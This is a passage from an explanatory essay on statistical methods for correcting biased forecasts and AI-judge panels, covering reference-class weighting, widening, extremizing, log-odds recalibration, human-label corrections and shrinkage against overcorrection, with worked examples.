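Here P is the forecasters' average squared error, C is the average squared error from predicting 24 months every time, and X is the average product of the two errors. For the five projects, these are 165.4, 55 and 34.2, so the class gets a weight of 0.86 and the combined forecast is 22.5 months. This calculation makes the class look slightly more accurate than it is, because the same five projects helped to set its median. The method fails if the project doesn't belong in the class, and it counts the record twice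 if the forecasters have already taken it into account.

*Widening* stretches the distribution around its centre until past outcomes fall inside it as often as they should. It needs a record of past errors, and is the right correction when a panel misses on both sides. It can't fix a shared bias on its own, because it leaves the centre at 13.2 months. But a shifted forecast usually has to be widened too, because the shift is uncertain and projects vary. The errors on the five projects have a standard deviation of 7.4 months. With both sources of uncertainty included, the shifted forecast of 24.2 months has an 80% interval from about 12 to 37 months.

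*Recruiting members with different assumptions* can help when no records exist. Suppose a sixth person assumes two suppliers will be late and forecasts 30 months. The forecasts now bracket 24, although the plain average rises only to 16. Giving the newcomer 64% of the weight would raise the average to 24, but without a record we have no good way of knowing that 64% is right, and the newcomer might just be a pessimist.

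New members may also share the old bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight AI judges and found that the more accurate ones were less biased, but still biased. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 14.7% of the verdicts from one of the strongest. Irrelevant padding also affected strong judges less than weak ones. Replacing weak judges with strong ones would therefore have reduced these biases without removing them.

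Dropping the weak members can even be a mistake. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when people have correct labels to adjust a panel's probabilities, keeping all the judges usually works better than keeping only the most accurate. A judge that is often wrong in a predictable way still provides information once we know the pattern. Dropping the weaker forecasting bots greatly improved the team's score in the Metaculus comparison, but a plain combination, without that adjustment, can't make use of their errors.

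### Extremizing

For yes-or-no questions, a popular correction is *extremizing*, which moves a pooled probability p further from 50%. One common formula is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a greater than 1

Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, explains the reason with an example of two doctors. One sees only a patient's scan and the other only a blood test, and each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Any average of the two is 90%, but someone who saw both good results should be more confident. If 80% of such patients are healthy and the tests are independent, each result multiplies the odds by 2.25, and the combined chance is about 95%.

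Satopää proves that if forecasters use different information and each is calibrated, a weighted average of their forecasts is underconfident. So when forecasters are calibrated, it can be right to go outside the range of their forecasts. Extremizing can also fix a shared tendency to be too cautious. In the earlier example, three people's forecasts averaged a 70% chance that each of 100 projects would finish on time, and 90 did. With a = 2.6, the formula turns 70% into 90%.

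The proof doesn't apply if the forecasters share a bias, because then they aren't calibrated. Extremizing makes matters worse when the bias has put the pool on the wrong side of 50%, or too far from 50% on the right side. The five forecasters' more generous pool gave a 15% chance of the project taking 24 months or longer, but half of similar projects took that long. Extremizing with a = 2 turns the 15% into 3%. If the true chance is 50%, the expected Brier score (lower is better) worsens from 0.37 to 0.47. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The same formula would have turned the tournament's pooled 5% for AI reaching gold level at the Maths Olympiad into 0.3%.

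A safer method corrects the bias before adjusting the confidence. We can convert the probability to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit

corrected log odds = c + a × log odds

to resolved questions. The constant c removes a lean towards "yes" or "no", and a controls how extreme the forecasts are. Moving 15% to 50% takes a constant of 1.73 if a is 1. Like any regression, it needs a fair number of independent questions, and extremizing by itself assumes without checking that c is zero.

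### Correcting judges with human labels

Panels of AI judges are easier to correct than most forecasters, because people can label a sample of the answers straight away instead of waiting years for an outcome. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a fixed shift for this purpose:

corrected share = share the judge accepts − average judge error on the labelled sample

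The average error is the share of labelled answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. The earlier judge accepted 60% of a set of answers when only half were correct, so the labelled sample would show an error of about 10 percentage points.

The shift removes the bias on average, but it adds noise from the small labelled sample. With 2,000 unlabelled answers and 200 labelled ones, the paper's variance formula gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give 3.5, so this judge barely improves the estimate. A more accurate judge, which accepts 98% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, would lower the standard error to 2.0 and save much more human work.

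*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests a more flexible correction. The method learns from many cheap AI ratings which hidden qualities make answers differ, then uses a small set of human labels to estimate how much people care about each quality. On benchmarks for generating images and text, this predicted human preferences better than human labels alone did, even when the individual judges were weak or misaligned with people. A judge that reliably prefers the worse answer is still useful once the labels show that its ratings should be reversed. With as little as 10% of the human labels, the method could also recover how people ranked AI models in separate task categories.

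No such correction can supply information that all the judges leave out. If every judge on a panel rates only the length of an answer, for example, no adjustment of their ratings can reveal whether the answer is accurate. The method also assumes that a few underlying qualities explain all the ratings, so it could do worse on panels where that isn't true.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses experiments on the judges to find shared biases, since scores alone can't separate a shared bias from quality. It changes a superficial feature of an answer, compares the scores before and after, and chooses weights that make the panel less sensitive to such changes. This improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on yes-or-no and preference tasks. We could run a similar test for the five forecasters by showing comparable people the same plan with and without an impressive cover. But if their forecasts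 are 11 months too short for both versions, the comparison won't reveal that error, so we would still need finished projects.

### Overcorrection

All of these corrections rely on the next error resembling past ones, but forecasters learn. *The Outside View isn't magic* distinguishes gaps in people's model of a situation from human biases. People tend to find and fix the gaps when they meet the situation regularly, but biases such as undue optimism about their own plans rarely disappear just because more data comes in. So we should expect a correction to go out of date sooner if the bias came from a gap that the forecasters have since noticed.

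Suppose the errors for the five past projects, in the order they finished, were −21, −17, −6, −6 and −5 months. The average is still −11, but the last three average only −5.7. If that is the current bias, adding 11 months would make the next forecast 5.3 months too long, which is hardly better than leaving it alone. A shift reduces the expected squared error only if the true bias is in the expected direction and more than half as large as the shift. An 11-month shift is therefore harmful if the forecasters' bias has fallen below 5.5 months.

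Forecasters may also correct themselves. After a run of low forecasts, they might add several months before anyone else adjusts their numbers, so the project gets two corrections for one bias. Planners may also lower their estimates because they expect an uplift. Asking people for their uncorrected forecast, keeping it, and applying the correction separately makes a change in recent errors easier to notice. With enough cases, we can also give recent errors more weight, although this makes the estimated correction noisier.

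Because small records are unreliable, it is sensible to apply only part of the measured shift. The formula that earlier combined a narrow reference class with a broad one works here as well, with zero in place of the broad class's average. The share of the measured shift to keep is

n / (n + s²/τ²)

where n is the number of independent past cases, s² is the variance of the errors from case to case, and τ is a guess at how large lasting biases usually are in groups like this one. For the five projects, s² is about 55. If lasting biases are typically around 5 months, s²/τ² is about 2.2. The table shows how much of an 11-month shift to apply, assuming the average error is the same however many projects we have.

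| Past projects | Share kept | Shift in months | Corrected forecast in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 47% | 5.2 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 69% | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 9.0 | 22.2 |
| 30 | 93% | 10.2 | 23.4 |

With five projects we would forecast 20.8 months instead of 24.2. If the true bias is now only 5.7 months, the smaller shift leaves the forecast 1.9 months too long instead of 5.3. The guess about τ matters most with few cases. Someone who thinks biases of 10 months are common would keep 90% of the shift after five projects. If we know that other teams in the same company are typically eight months too optimistic, it makes more sense to shrink the estimate towards eight months than towards zero.

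The number n should count independent cases. For forecasts of AI test scores, the dozens of missed medians come from only two or three separate periods of rapid progress, so n is two or three. If s²/τ² were also about 2.2 for these forecasts, which nobody has measured, we should raise the next one by only about half of the average past miss. People who follow AI closely have had smaller misses, in both directions, so there is little reason to adjust their forecasts.
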